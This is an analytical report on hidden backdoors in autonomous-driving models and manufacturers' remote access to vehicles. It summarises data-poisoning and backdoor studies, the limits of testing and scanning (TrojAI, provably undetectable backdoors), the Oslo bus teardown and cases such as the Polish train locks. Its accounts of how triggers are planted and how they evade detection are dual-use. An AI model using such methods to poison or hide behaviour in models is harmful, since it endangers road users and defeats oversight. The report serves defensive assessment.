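The most detailed recent experiment tested a video world model, which uses the last few camera frames to predict what happens next in the scene. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) further trained an openly available model on 28,130 short sequences from recorded drives, 5% of them altered. The altered model learned to predict that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow would vanish. When the rider was visible in all the input frames, the rider disappeared from the predicted scene in 92.5% of cases. In 90.3% of cases, the planning module, which uses these predictions, planned to keep driving when it should have slowed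 down or stopped. Both errors occurred together in 86.2% of cases. Without the rider, the quality of the predictions and the accuracy of the planned paths were comparable to those of a clean model.

The researchers had trained the planning module only on clean data, so the result suggests that a firm supplying one part of the driving software could affect how another firm's honestly trained part behaves. Their attacker could alter a small share of the training sequences but could not change the driving examples or the software that runs in the car. They tested everything on recorded data, not in a vehicle.

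Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors on four lane-detection models in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. The backdoors make lane markings disappear, shift sideways or bend in the model's output. The triggers are images of objects that look natural on a road, and without them the model is meant to work normally. The researchers ran digital and physical experiments and report an average improvement in success rate of 10.87% over earlier methods. They assumed that the attacker has the original training data and knows which type of model the victim will use. Some of the researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, so at least one manufacturer has staff who study these attacks.

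Traffic signs are still a popular target. *FIGhost* (2025) used fluorescent ink that acts as a trigger under ultraviolet light, and tested it by driving a car on a closed road. The study evaluated only the AI component, not how a complete vehicle would respond. According to the paper, the attack may fail if the ultraviolet lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign.

For driving models that process language, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined graffiti in the scene with a trigger in the language input. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against the DriveVLM-Large model, with only 2.5% of the training data poisoned. The reported false positive rate was 0%, which appears to mean that the backdoor never activated without its trigger.

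A backdoor's trigger can be the movement of other cars rather than an object. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in end-to-end driving agents, which use one model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The backdoor activates when other cars drive in a certain pattern, and the researchers trained the agent to ignore patterns that were merely similar. After a crash, investigators would find no sticker or paint at the scene, and the traffic beforehand would have looked ordinary.

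Lidar models are vulnerable too. The attack in *Mirage* (2026) is "clean-label", meaning that the poisoned training examples have correct labels, so a carmaker checking a labelling contractor's work would find no mistakes in them.

These attackers all need some access to training. A supplier that records the scenes, labels them or trains the model already has this access under its contract, and it usually knows the type of model as well. A common objection to backdoor research, that criminals or foreign hackers would struggle to get such access, is therefore weaker when a state coerces a supplier. The assumptions in the experiments are quite realistic for this attacker, and the main doubts concern what happens after the model leaves the supplier.

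### What a million tests without a failure prove

Carmakers test driving models on very large numbers of scenes, but even this much testing may not reveal a backdoor, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a tester draws $n$ scenes at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

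$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the tester can be fairly confident that the model fails in no more than about three scenes per million. This is useful for assessing ordinary mistakes.

Now suppose the model contains a backdoor that reacts to a secret 40-bit code somewhere in its input. There are $2^{40}$ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. The chance that a million random tests include the right one is

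$$\frac{10^6}{2^{40}} \approx 9\times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in a million. The tester will almost certainly see a clean record and calculate the same bound as before. The bound is also correct, because with random inputs the backdoor really does cause failures far less often than three times per million. But an attacker who knows the code can make the model fail every time. The calculation only covers inputs that arrive in the same way as the test scenes, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

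More testing hardly helps. To have an even chance of finding the code, the tester would need about 760 billion random tests, which would take 24 years at a thousand tests per second. A 50-bit code would take about a thousand times longer.

A visual trigger is easier to find than a random code because testers can encounter it in ordinary traffic. If the trigger were a delivery rider in yellow, a tester who filmed enough of these riders might notice that the model repeatedly failed to detect them. A careful attacker would choose something rarer, or a combination of common things. The backdoor could also stay inactive whenever conditions resemble a test, as the emissions-cheating software in some diesel cars did.

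### Scanning a model for hidden behaviour

An inspector can examine the model itself instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up. The largest effort to develop such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published its results in January 2026 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The evaluators trained many models, put backdoors into some of them, and ran the research teams' detection software on models the teams had never seen.

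The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has a set of similar models for comparison, but it performs much worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that would make the model give wrong answers. Finding an unusually effective pattern makes the model suspect. This method takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

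The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for selected rounds.

| Type of model | Date of round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
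| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, more varied models and data | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game world | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic analysis | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Object detection is the closest of these tasks to what a car's perception model does. One scanner, ODSCAN, averaged 94% accuracy on 594 object detectors, 290 of which had backdoors, while older scanners adapted to the task reached 61%. It took a few hundred seconds per model, compared with an average of 50 hours for some earlier methods, so a carmaker could easily run it. However, ODSCAN searches for patches that someone could attach to an object, so it would probably miss a trigger such as several cars moving in a certain pattern.

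The 94% accuracy understates the problem of false alarms, because about half of the test models had backdoors and the share among real suppliers' models is presumably tiny. For example, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flagged 6% of clean models and missed 6% of those with backdoors would flag about 61 models out of 1,000, and 60 of them would be clean. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more backdoors.

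False alarms also persist because clean models often have weaknesses that come from shortcuts learned from the training data, such as associating cows with grass. In object detectors, a patch that exploits such a weakness can succeed more than half the time. A scanner's imperfect reconstruction of a real trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time, so the two can look much the same. Reese and colleagues call the weaknesses in clean models "natural Trojans" and describe false positives as a persistent challenge. This overlap would help a state, because a supplier confronted with a suspicious pattern could plausibly call it an honest flaw.

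The detectors also tended to fit the conditions of each round too closely. Many worked well across different architectures but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Inspectors outside the programme would not have hundreds of similar models, already labelled clean or altered, for tuning their software. Some teams adapted their methods to work with little data, but Reese and colleagues still list this as an area that needs more research.

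Weaker backdoors, which do not work every time, can be harder to find. When the evaluators tested detectors on them in a round on question-answering models, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but the worst of them dropped to roughly chance level on the weaker backdoors. The test on weaker backdoors in that round included only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Detecting weaker backdoors matters because a state attacking a large fleet could accept one that works only some of the time.

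A backdoor is hard to remove even after it has been found. In a test on street-sign classifiers, the best method compared the network's internal activity with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected the output. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 7%, while accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at 96%. Deleting suspicious parameters left a success rate of 24% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 71%. The correction method was less effective when the reference images came from a different domain. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so the safest response to a confirmed backdoor would be to discard the model, which is expensive if the whole fleet runs on it.

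All of these methods except testing from the outside require access to the model's parameters or internal activity. A carmaker that buys perception software as a closed package usually lacks that access, and the supplier that has it may be under pressure from a foreign state.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

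Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can run the model on chosen inputs but cannot look inside it, such as a carmaker with a closed package. The method uses a digital signature scheme, the same kind of cryptography that protects software updates. The altered model gives a different answer only if the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ would mean breaking the signature scheme. The proof assumes that the scheme is secure and that the inspector has realistic computing power. The backdoor can also survive further training of the model.

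The other result holds even when the inspector has the complete model and its training data, but only for certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer and random features. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and manipulates only the random numbers. The proof relies on problems that experts believe to be hard, such as certain lattice problems. The networks in cars are much deeper, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other common training methods.

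The theorems show what is possible in principle, but delivering such a trigger to a car might be difficult. A signature consists of exact digital values, and dirt, glare and sensor noise would corrupt them if they came through a camera. A digital channel, such as map data or a message from the back end, would work better.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a more recent paper, gives more hope of finding backdoors when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Kaneko argues that if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way either.

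Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. With a simple secret key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. None of these were driving models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

The two papers roughly correspond to two kinds of supplier, a labelling contractor and a firm that runs the training. Kaneko's result covers a contractor that changes only labels. It does not cover a training firm, which also controls the random numbers and can change parameters directly. It also excludes attackers who design the training images around a secret rule, which a seller of simulated scenes might be able to do.

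Kaneko's defender also needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. These may come from deliberate attempts to provoke failures or from an investigation after an incident. The defender may have none before an attacker first uses the backdoor, so Kaneko's result is more useful for stopping a second attack than for preventing the first.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on detection. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand cryptographic proof that the provider ran the training correctly. This suits a buyer who only rents computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder when the provider contributes the expertise, as suppliers of driving software do. Another defence adds random noise to every input, which can disrupt a delicate trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trigger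 to withstand it.

### From the laboratory to a car on the road

A success rate in these experiments is the share of triggered inputs that make the model produce a wrong output, not the share that cause a crash. Several steps between the model and the vehicle's behaviour on the road could weaken a backdoor, and researchers have studied some of them much more thoroughly than others.

Carmakers regularly produce new versions of their models, and retraining can weaken a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained an altered US traffic-sign model to classify Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, so the backdoor survived in a weaker form. When they strengthened the backdoor, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell too, to 68.3%, which a buyer might have noticed. In both cases they retrained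 only the last layers, which is a mild test. Shuai and colleagues kept the altered world model fixed while they trained the planning module, so their result does not show that the backdoor would survive retraining of the world model. A supplier that trains every version could plant the backdoor again each time, but one that provided only the starting model could not be sure it would last.

Sensor fusion may help if only one sensor's model is compromised. Shuai and colleagues used only the front camera. In a car with lidar, a rider missed by the camera model would still produce a lidar echo, and whether the car braked would depend on how the fusion software resolved the conflict. The software may not resolve it correctly. *AdvMTO* cites work in which patches targeting only cameras also misled models that combine cameras with lidar, though those models were unaltered and it is uncertain how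 well the finding applies to backdoors. If the backdoor is in the fusion or planning software, additional sensors offer little protection.

The rest of the driving system can also compensate for a model's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not affect the behaviour of the complete system. Tracking software, for instance, can keep tracking an object for several frames after the detector has lost it. The paper also cites a counterexample by Sato and colleagues, whose road-surface patches made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Both studies attacked unaltered models. An independent emergency brake might prevent some collisions caused by a backdoor, but it would probably be less effective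 if the backdoor made the car drift out of its lane.

A backdoor's chance of success also depends on whether the carmaker cooperates and how much of the software the supplier controls. An honest carmaker changes the supplier's model during integration and may retrain it on its own data, and the supplier cannot easily test the backdoor in the finished car. The backdoor might stop working, or it might activate at the wrong time and be noticed. These are serious obstacles for a Tier 2 or Tier 3 firm that contributes data or a small component, and the experiments give little indication of how often such a firm would overcome them. A coerced carmaker, or a supplier that delivers the complete driving software and its updates, can test the backdoor in its own test vehicles and repair it whenever a new version breaks it.

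## What tests of vehicles in service have found

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, asked experts to take apart two of its electric buses to find out whether a manufacturer could still access a bus after selling it, and what it could change. Laboratory experiments cannot show this for a particular vehicle. The buses had little driving AI, but the results led to inquiries in several other countries.

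### Two buses in a mine

Ruter chose a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL to represent the range of its fleet. MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that Ruter secretly moved the buses to Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the experts dismantled them in an isolated room. The site, a disused mine, blocked outside signals. An Associated Press photograph in Newsday shows the Yutong bus under test on 14 August 2025.

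Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This access used the mobile network and a Romanian SIM card, and included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

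The experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform whose clients include Yutong. The platform's provider has since fixed them. A company that distributes updates for several manufacturers could give a hacker or a state a way into all of their vehicles.

Even Ruter, which owns the buses, had trouble describing their data flows. It first reported that the cameras had no internet connection, but its *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, states that they send images over the internet through a retrofitted system that transmits only to the bus operators.

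The test is weak evidence about Chinese buses in particular because it compared a new Chinese bus with an older Dutch one. The difference in remote access may be due more to age than to origin. Ruter has since stressed that its findings concern the technology that connects modern buses to the internet, wherever they are made.

### An access path and a "kill switch"

Some reports went further than Ruter had. The Associated Press story in Newsday opened by saying that the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", and quoted Ruter's "in theory" only in the next paragraph. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reproduced a social media post claiming that Yutong could detonate its buses remotely, which Ruter had never suggested. *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, by the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, was more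 careful. It explained that "kill switch" refers to a technical possibility and that the buses contain no such switch. It also reported that, according to the Norwegians, nobody could use the connection to steer a bus into an accident.

Ruter found an access path, which is a connection the manufacturer controls to a system the bus needs in order to run. To prove that a kill switch exists, the testers would have had to find a command or an update that stops the bus and show that the bus accepts it. Ruter reported no shutdown, but a manufacturer that can replace the software can write a stop command later.

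electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) took Ruter's remark that the bus's systems were barely integrated as a sign that nobody had tried to conceal the access. That is electrive's own interpretation. Ruter mentioned the low integration for a practical reason, which was that a single connection to the critical functions is easy to cut off.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and do not affect vehicle control. It also said it stores EU vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt. Yutong has separately said that the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering.

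Ruter's finding concerned the battery and power supply, so the point about brakes and steering does not answer it. The two accounts of the updates are harder to reconcile, but both could be accurate if Yutong has so far updated only minor functions over a connection that would allow it to do more. In that case the limit is company policy, and a state that coerces the company can order it to change that policy. Storing data in Frankfurt does not affect who can send software to the bus.

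### Cutting the connection, or watching it

Ruter tightened the security requirements in its tenders and began developing firewalls to keep control of the buses local. By June 2026 it could monitor and delay signals before they reached the Yutong buses.

How much the delay helps depends on what the operator can read. If the manufacturer encrypts an update, the operator may learn little beyond its size and timing. If the file is readable, specialists can look for changes to ordinary program code, but checking a new perception model would involve all the difficulties of scanning for backdoors. The delay is probably most useful in a crisis, when an operator could hold back all updates.

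Some Finnish operators have disconnected their Yutong buses altogether. A manager at the Helsinki transport authority told MTV Uutiset that this disables remote diagnostics and may complicate repairs under warranty. About half of the authority's buses are electric and half of those are Yutongs, so these problems could affect at most about a quarter of its fleet. A disconnected bus also receives no wireless security updates. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in an opinion article, *ITS Norway mener*, that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem. Tjomsland belongs to the project that tested the buses.

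Isolation will also become harder. Ruter's experts likened the functions of current buses to those of a 2016 car and warned that the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and automated driving. They want Norway to set requirements before the next generation of buses arrives with more closely integrated systems. Ruter planned to test more vehicles in 2026.

### Inquiries in other countries

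Denmark's largest transport authority, Movia, had 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. After the Norwegian test, Movia began to review the risks of data misuse and remote deactivation, according to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a note to Copenhagen's politicians. The Danish civil protection agency, SAMSIK, knew of no buses that had been deactivated remotely but thought their connected subsystems could be exploited.

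Movia commissioned the consultancy EY to assess buses from Yutong, BYD, Golden Dragon and several European manufacturers, and released the result on 16 September 2026. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found the risks real but manageable, and found no evidence that Asian manufacturers generally have lower cybersecurity standards than others. EY attributed the risks to remote connections, software updates and advanced driver assistance. It recommended contracts that require openness about remote access, quick reporting of incidents and a way to disconnect functions, such as removing the SIM card.

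However, EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses, as EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out. Yutong's documents met all of the criteria in the software update category. This is reasonable evidence that Yutong has orderly procedures but almost no evidence about coercion, because a company under secret orders would fill in the questionnaire the same way. The Danish review therefore does not contradict the Norwegian test. Less than two weeks later, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads can be disabled over the internet and that Movia would tighten security.

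In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) looked into the country's roughly 700 Yutong buses. Press accounts from 2026 report that remote deactivation is "technically possible" but that there is no good evidence it has ever happened. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* attributes the first conclusion to the NCSC, while Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата*, which relies on British newspapers, attributes it to unnamed experts. DonanımHaber also reports that the British government did not plan to ban the buses.

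Singapore's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it that the existing electric buses could not receive remote commands, and that independent technical assessments were under way. Zurich's transport operator has ordered Yutong buses for 2027. In Watson's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei den China-Bussen?*, the operator responded to the Norwegian concerns by citing penetration tests and type approval under UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. In a penetration test, testers look for openings that an outsider could use, so a bus could pass with the manufacturer's own connection intact.

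The most detailed official assessment comes from Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet. Its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) states that a supplier with direct access for updates could affect how a vehicle works, and that all types of modern bus may have this weakness. The ministry considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands unlikely but does not rule out digital attacks on Norwegian buses. It is also worried that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses could come from countries outside Norway's security partnerships by 2033, and that an attack on a single supplier could then disable much of the fleet. The ministry says it does not yet know enough to choose technical countermeasures.

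### How far outsiders have reached into cars

Security researchers showed long before the bus test that attackers can reach a car's controls through its internet connection. In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile connection of a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system to interfere with the car from miles away while a Wired journalist drove it on a highway in St. Louis. They turned on the wipers and cut the transmission so that the car lost speed, and later disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked this means of access on its network. Owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or go to a dealer.

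Researchers have since found that they can often control a car through the manufacturer's servers instead of attacking the car itself. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a web portal for Subaru's employees. It let them unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and look up a year of location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report, but employees, the people a state would approach, could still use the portal's functions.

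Later in 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky presented an audit of an unnamed carmaker. Its researchers started from a flaw in a contractor's publicly accessible application and eventually gained control of vehicles' telematics units. Kaspersky said that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving. Outsiders cannot check the result without knowing the manufacturer, but it suggests that a contractor's weak security can expose a whole fleet. Also in 2025, the company PCAutomotive showed that it could remotely turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, even while the car was moving.

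Outsiders who know far less about these systems than the manufacturers do have managed to interfere with the cars, which makes it harder to argue that manufacturers lack the technical means to do so. None of this is evidence that a state was involved.

### Simulating the manufacturer

In 2026 the ABC television programme *Four Corners* broadcast a demonstration by the Australian security company Fortify Labs on a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. The company's *BYD Shark 6* (2026) says the task was to simulate a manufacturer's remote access and show how someone could abuse it. Fortify Labs therefore assumed that BYD has this access and did not prove it.

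The testers needed physical access to the car to install their own software on the central screen's computer, but could then control that software remotely. They had removed BYD's SIM card and used their own internet connection, so the test did not involve the manufacturer's servers. In a separate part of the demonstration, they imitated a compromised control unit by connecting a small computer to the car's internal wiring, which they used to switch off the lights and start the wipers.

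BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026). The objection is fair for the lights and wipers, because the demonstration did not show that they could be reached from the internet. But Fortify Labs had itself disclosed that it tapped into the wiring, and most of what it demonstrated used only the software on the central computer. Fortify Labs also credited BYD with separating the car's systems, which kept the testers from reaching the cameras.

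BYD confirmed that it would fix the flaw in the central computer with an over-the-air update (Zurvas, 2026, *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*). This is a clear improvement in safety over 2015, when Jeep owners had to wait for a USB stick. Over-the-air updates also let BYD change the software on that computer in customers' cars, which is the kind of access that Fortify Labs had assumed.

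### What a vehicle test can and cannot settle

With enough time and a vehicle to dismantle, testers can trace which internal systems its connections reach and record where it sends data, though encryption may hide the content. If they can extract and read the software, they can also find functions that the manufacturer never disclosed. These findings are solid because another team can repeat them on the same model.

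Such a test cannot establish intent, because an update channel built for maintenance looks the same as one that a government hopes to use in a war. The Norwegian ministry's view that a Chinese attack on Chinese brands is unlikely is a judgement about a state's behaviour, which the test in the mine could not have confirmed or refuted.

A test result also applies only to the software in the vehicle that day, which the next update can replace. Manufacturers can usually send updates to individual vehicles too, so a clean result for one bus does not guarantee that other buses in the depot run the same code. If a state acts through updates, there may be nothing malicious to find until the day of the attack. In that case, the only warning sign a test can find is the access path, which is a good reason to take Ruter's finding seriously even though it is qualified with "in theory".

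### Has anyone tested the driving AI?

Neither the Norwegian test nor the Australian one examined a driving model for hidden behaviour. Ruter investigated surveillance and remote interference, Fortify Labs could not reach the cameras, and EY did a desk-based assessment. The lack of recorded attacks on in-vehicle AI does not show that none have occurred, because the best-known tests of Chinese vehicles were not designed to find them.

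Researchers have looked more closely at Tesla's driving software. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, analysed the Autopilot system and used small stickers on the road to make a car steer towards the oncoming lane. The lab was not looking for a backdoor, and its test exposed an unintended weakness in the model, as the 2026 attacks on Nvidia's Alpamayo did. In 2023 three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used physical access to break into an Autopilot computer and found a hidden setting, nicknamed "Elon mode", that let the car drive itself without the usual checks on the driver's attention.

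The Berlin result shows that outsiders can find an undisclosed function in driving software. But "Elon mode" was a setting in ordinary code, which an expert can read. To find a backdoor in the model's parameters, the researchers would have needed the scanning methods used in laboratory studies.

A carmaker or an authority could still extract the model from several cars of the same type and compare the copies. A difference that the manufacturer could not explain, for example between cars sold to the public and cars delivered to a ministry, would be a strong reason to investigate. Identical copies would not prove that the model is clean, since every car might contain the same backdoor.

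## What past cases of hidden functions, remote shut-off and withheld parts show

Vehicle tests can find an access path, but they cannot show whether anyone would use it. Incidents with other products can help, because in each one someone allegedly hid a function, shut off a machine remotely or cut off a supply. None involved a government forcing a supplier to alter a driving model, so each is evidence by analogy, and its weight depends on how closely it resembles that situation.

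### Farm machines that would not start in Chechnya

In spring 2022, Russian troops in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported that some of them ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, so the evidence for these details is limited. The NIS Cooperation Group attributes the shut-off to the manufacturer and cites it as a real case of a manufacturer using its remote access.

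The command to lock the machines protected their owner, and nobody has reported that a government asked for it. But it worked in wartime, in another country, and against the wishes of the people using the machines. The NIS Cooperation Group lists Stellantis, Ford, Volvo, Nissan and BMW among the carmakers with comparable anti-theft functions. It notes that a manufacturer may use them only with a clear legal basis, the owner's consent and the cooperation of local authorities. A vehicle that receives a valid command cannot check whether these legal conditions have been met.

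A shut-off can also be hard to tell from a fault. In late 2025 hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start. A large Russian dealer group blamed a lost satellite connection to the factory-fitted alarm. Some owners suspected a deliberate act, but nobody published evidence of one.

Both cases show that a vehicle can depend on a remote connection to run at all, which makes them similar to the threat. But they also differ greatly from it, because locking a vehicle does not change its driving AI.

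### The Polish trains

The best-documented allegation of a hidden function in a vehicle comes from the Polish railways. In 2022, several Impuls trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag for regional operators, would not start at the independent workshop Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). When SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of them to tow it, the working train stopped too, according to RailTarget. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced a contractual penalty for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

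The group copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and converted it back into readable code. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, they reported that some trains locked themselves after standing still for a set time, and that in some the lock depended on GPS positions matching the sites of independent workshops. They also reported that train 31WE-015 locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year, and unlocked itself each time on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the group's conclusions credible.

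Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings, because changing the program itself would have required new certification. This did not work on the train whose lock depended on the date, so the group left it as it was.

Newag denies building intentional failures into its trains ("We have not, do not, and will not") and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software, according to Railway Technology. In its copyright suit, however, Newag stated that the researchers had installed no modified software. Woźniak, who is openly critical of the company, argues that they therefore cannot have written the locks. This is a fair inference, but it does not rule out that someone else did so earlier. In May 2026 Newag said that an expert from a scientific institution, whom it had commissioned to audit the Impuls software, had not confirmed that the locks existed (wPolityce,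 *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*). An audit paid for by one party is weak evidence, particularly if others cannot check which copies of the software the expert examined.

The litigation began in Warsaw in 2024, when Newag sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). At the first hearing, in August that year, the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. By March 2026 the company was demanding more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in a separate case in Gdańsk, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). It also wants parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, an MP who raised the affair in committee and on social media.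 The suits were still running in May 2026. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

No state was involved in the alleged locks, and the suspected motive was to keep repair work for the manufacturer. They are still the closest known parallel to the EU's scenario of an altered driving model, in which a vehicle behaves differently depending on where it is. But Dragon Sector stressed that the Impuls software cannot be updated remotely. Whoever added the locks needed physical access to each train, whereas a carmaker can change a whole fleet from its servers.

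The way the locks were found offers little encouragement to anyone looking for a state's backdoor. A lock meant to bring in repair contracts has to trigger repeatedly, and the resulting failures gave SPS a reason to investigate. Volkswagen's emissions software likewise had to work in every official test. A state that wanted to cause harm in a crisis could keep a hidden function dormant until then. Dragon Sector also had trains to work on, a client with money at stake and, unlike anyone inspecting a driving model, a program written as ordinary code.

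### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that houses and the grid use. Like many cars, many inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them.

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries. Their displays showed a message that using the device there was not allowed. The American company Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, and owners had apparently bought the affected devices from other dealers. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorisation check and denied that its staff had switched anything off. Reuters later reported that the inverters had been disabled from China, but could not establish how many.

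Whichever account is right, the dispute was about sales territories, and there is no sign that the Chinese government was involved. But the manufacturer's software stopped equipment in people's homes because of the country it was in, and the owners learned that it could do this only when it happened. For in-vehicle AI, the case is good evidence that controlling exported products by location is practical, but it doesn't show what any state intends.

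The other inverter story is more alarming but much less certain. Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Its two sources were anonymous and named no manufacturer, and nobody published photographs or a technical analysis that others could check. The US Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious. A manufacturer may use the same circuit board in several products, including some that don't need its radio, or a supplier may have added the radio for maintenance without telling anyone.

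In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration circulated a warning about undocumented radios in inverters and batteries for roadside equipment. The warning gave the story some official backing, but outsiders still had nothing to examine, so the story is best treated as a plausible lead.

If it is accurate, it matters for vehicles because a second, unlisted radio would bypass Ruter's control over signals to its Yutong buses. Finding such a radio is easier than finding a backdoor in a model, though, because a radio is a physical part and has to transmit or receive to be useful.

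### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers carried by members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured about 3,000. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager operation. Israeli intelligence had arranged for the devices to be built with explosives hidden in their batteries and had sold them to Hezbollah through intermediaries.

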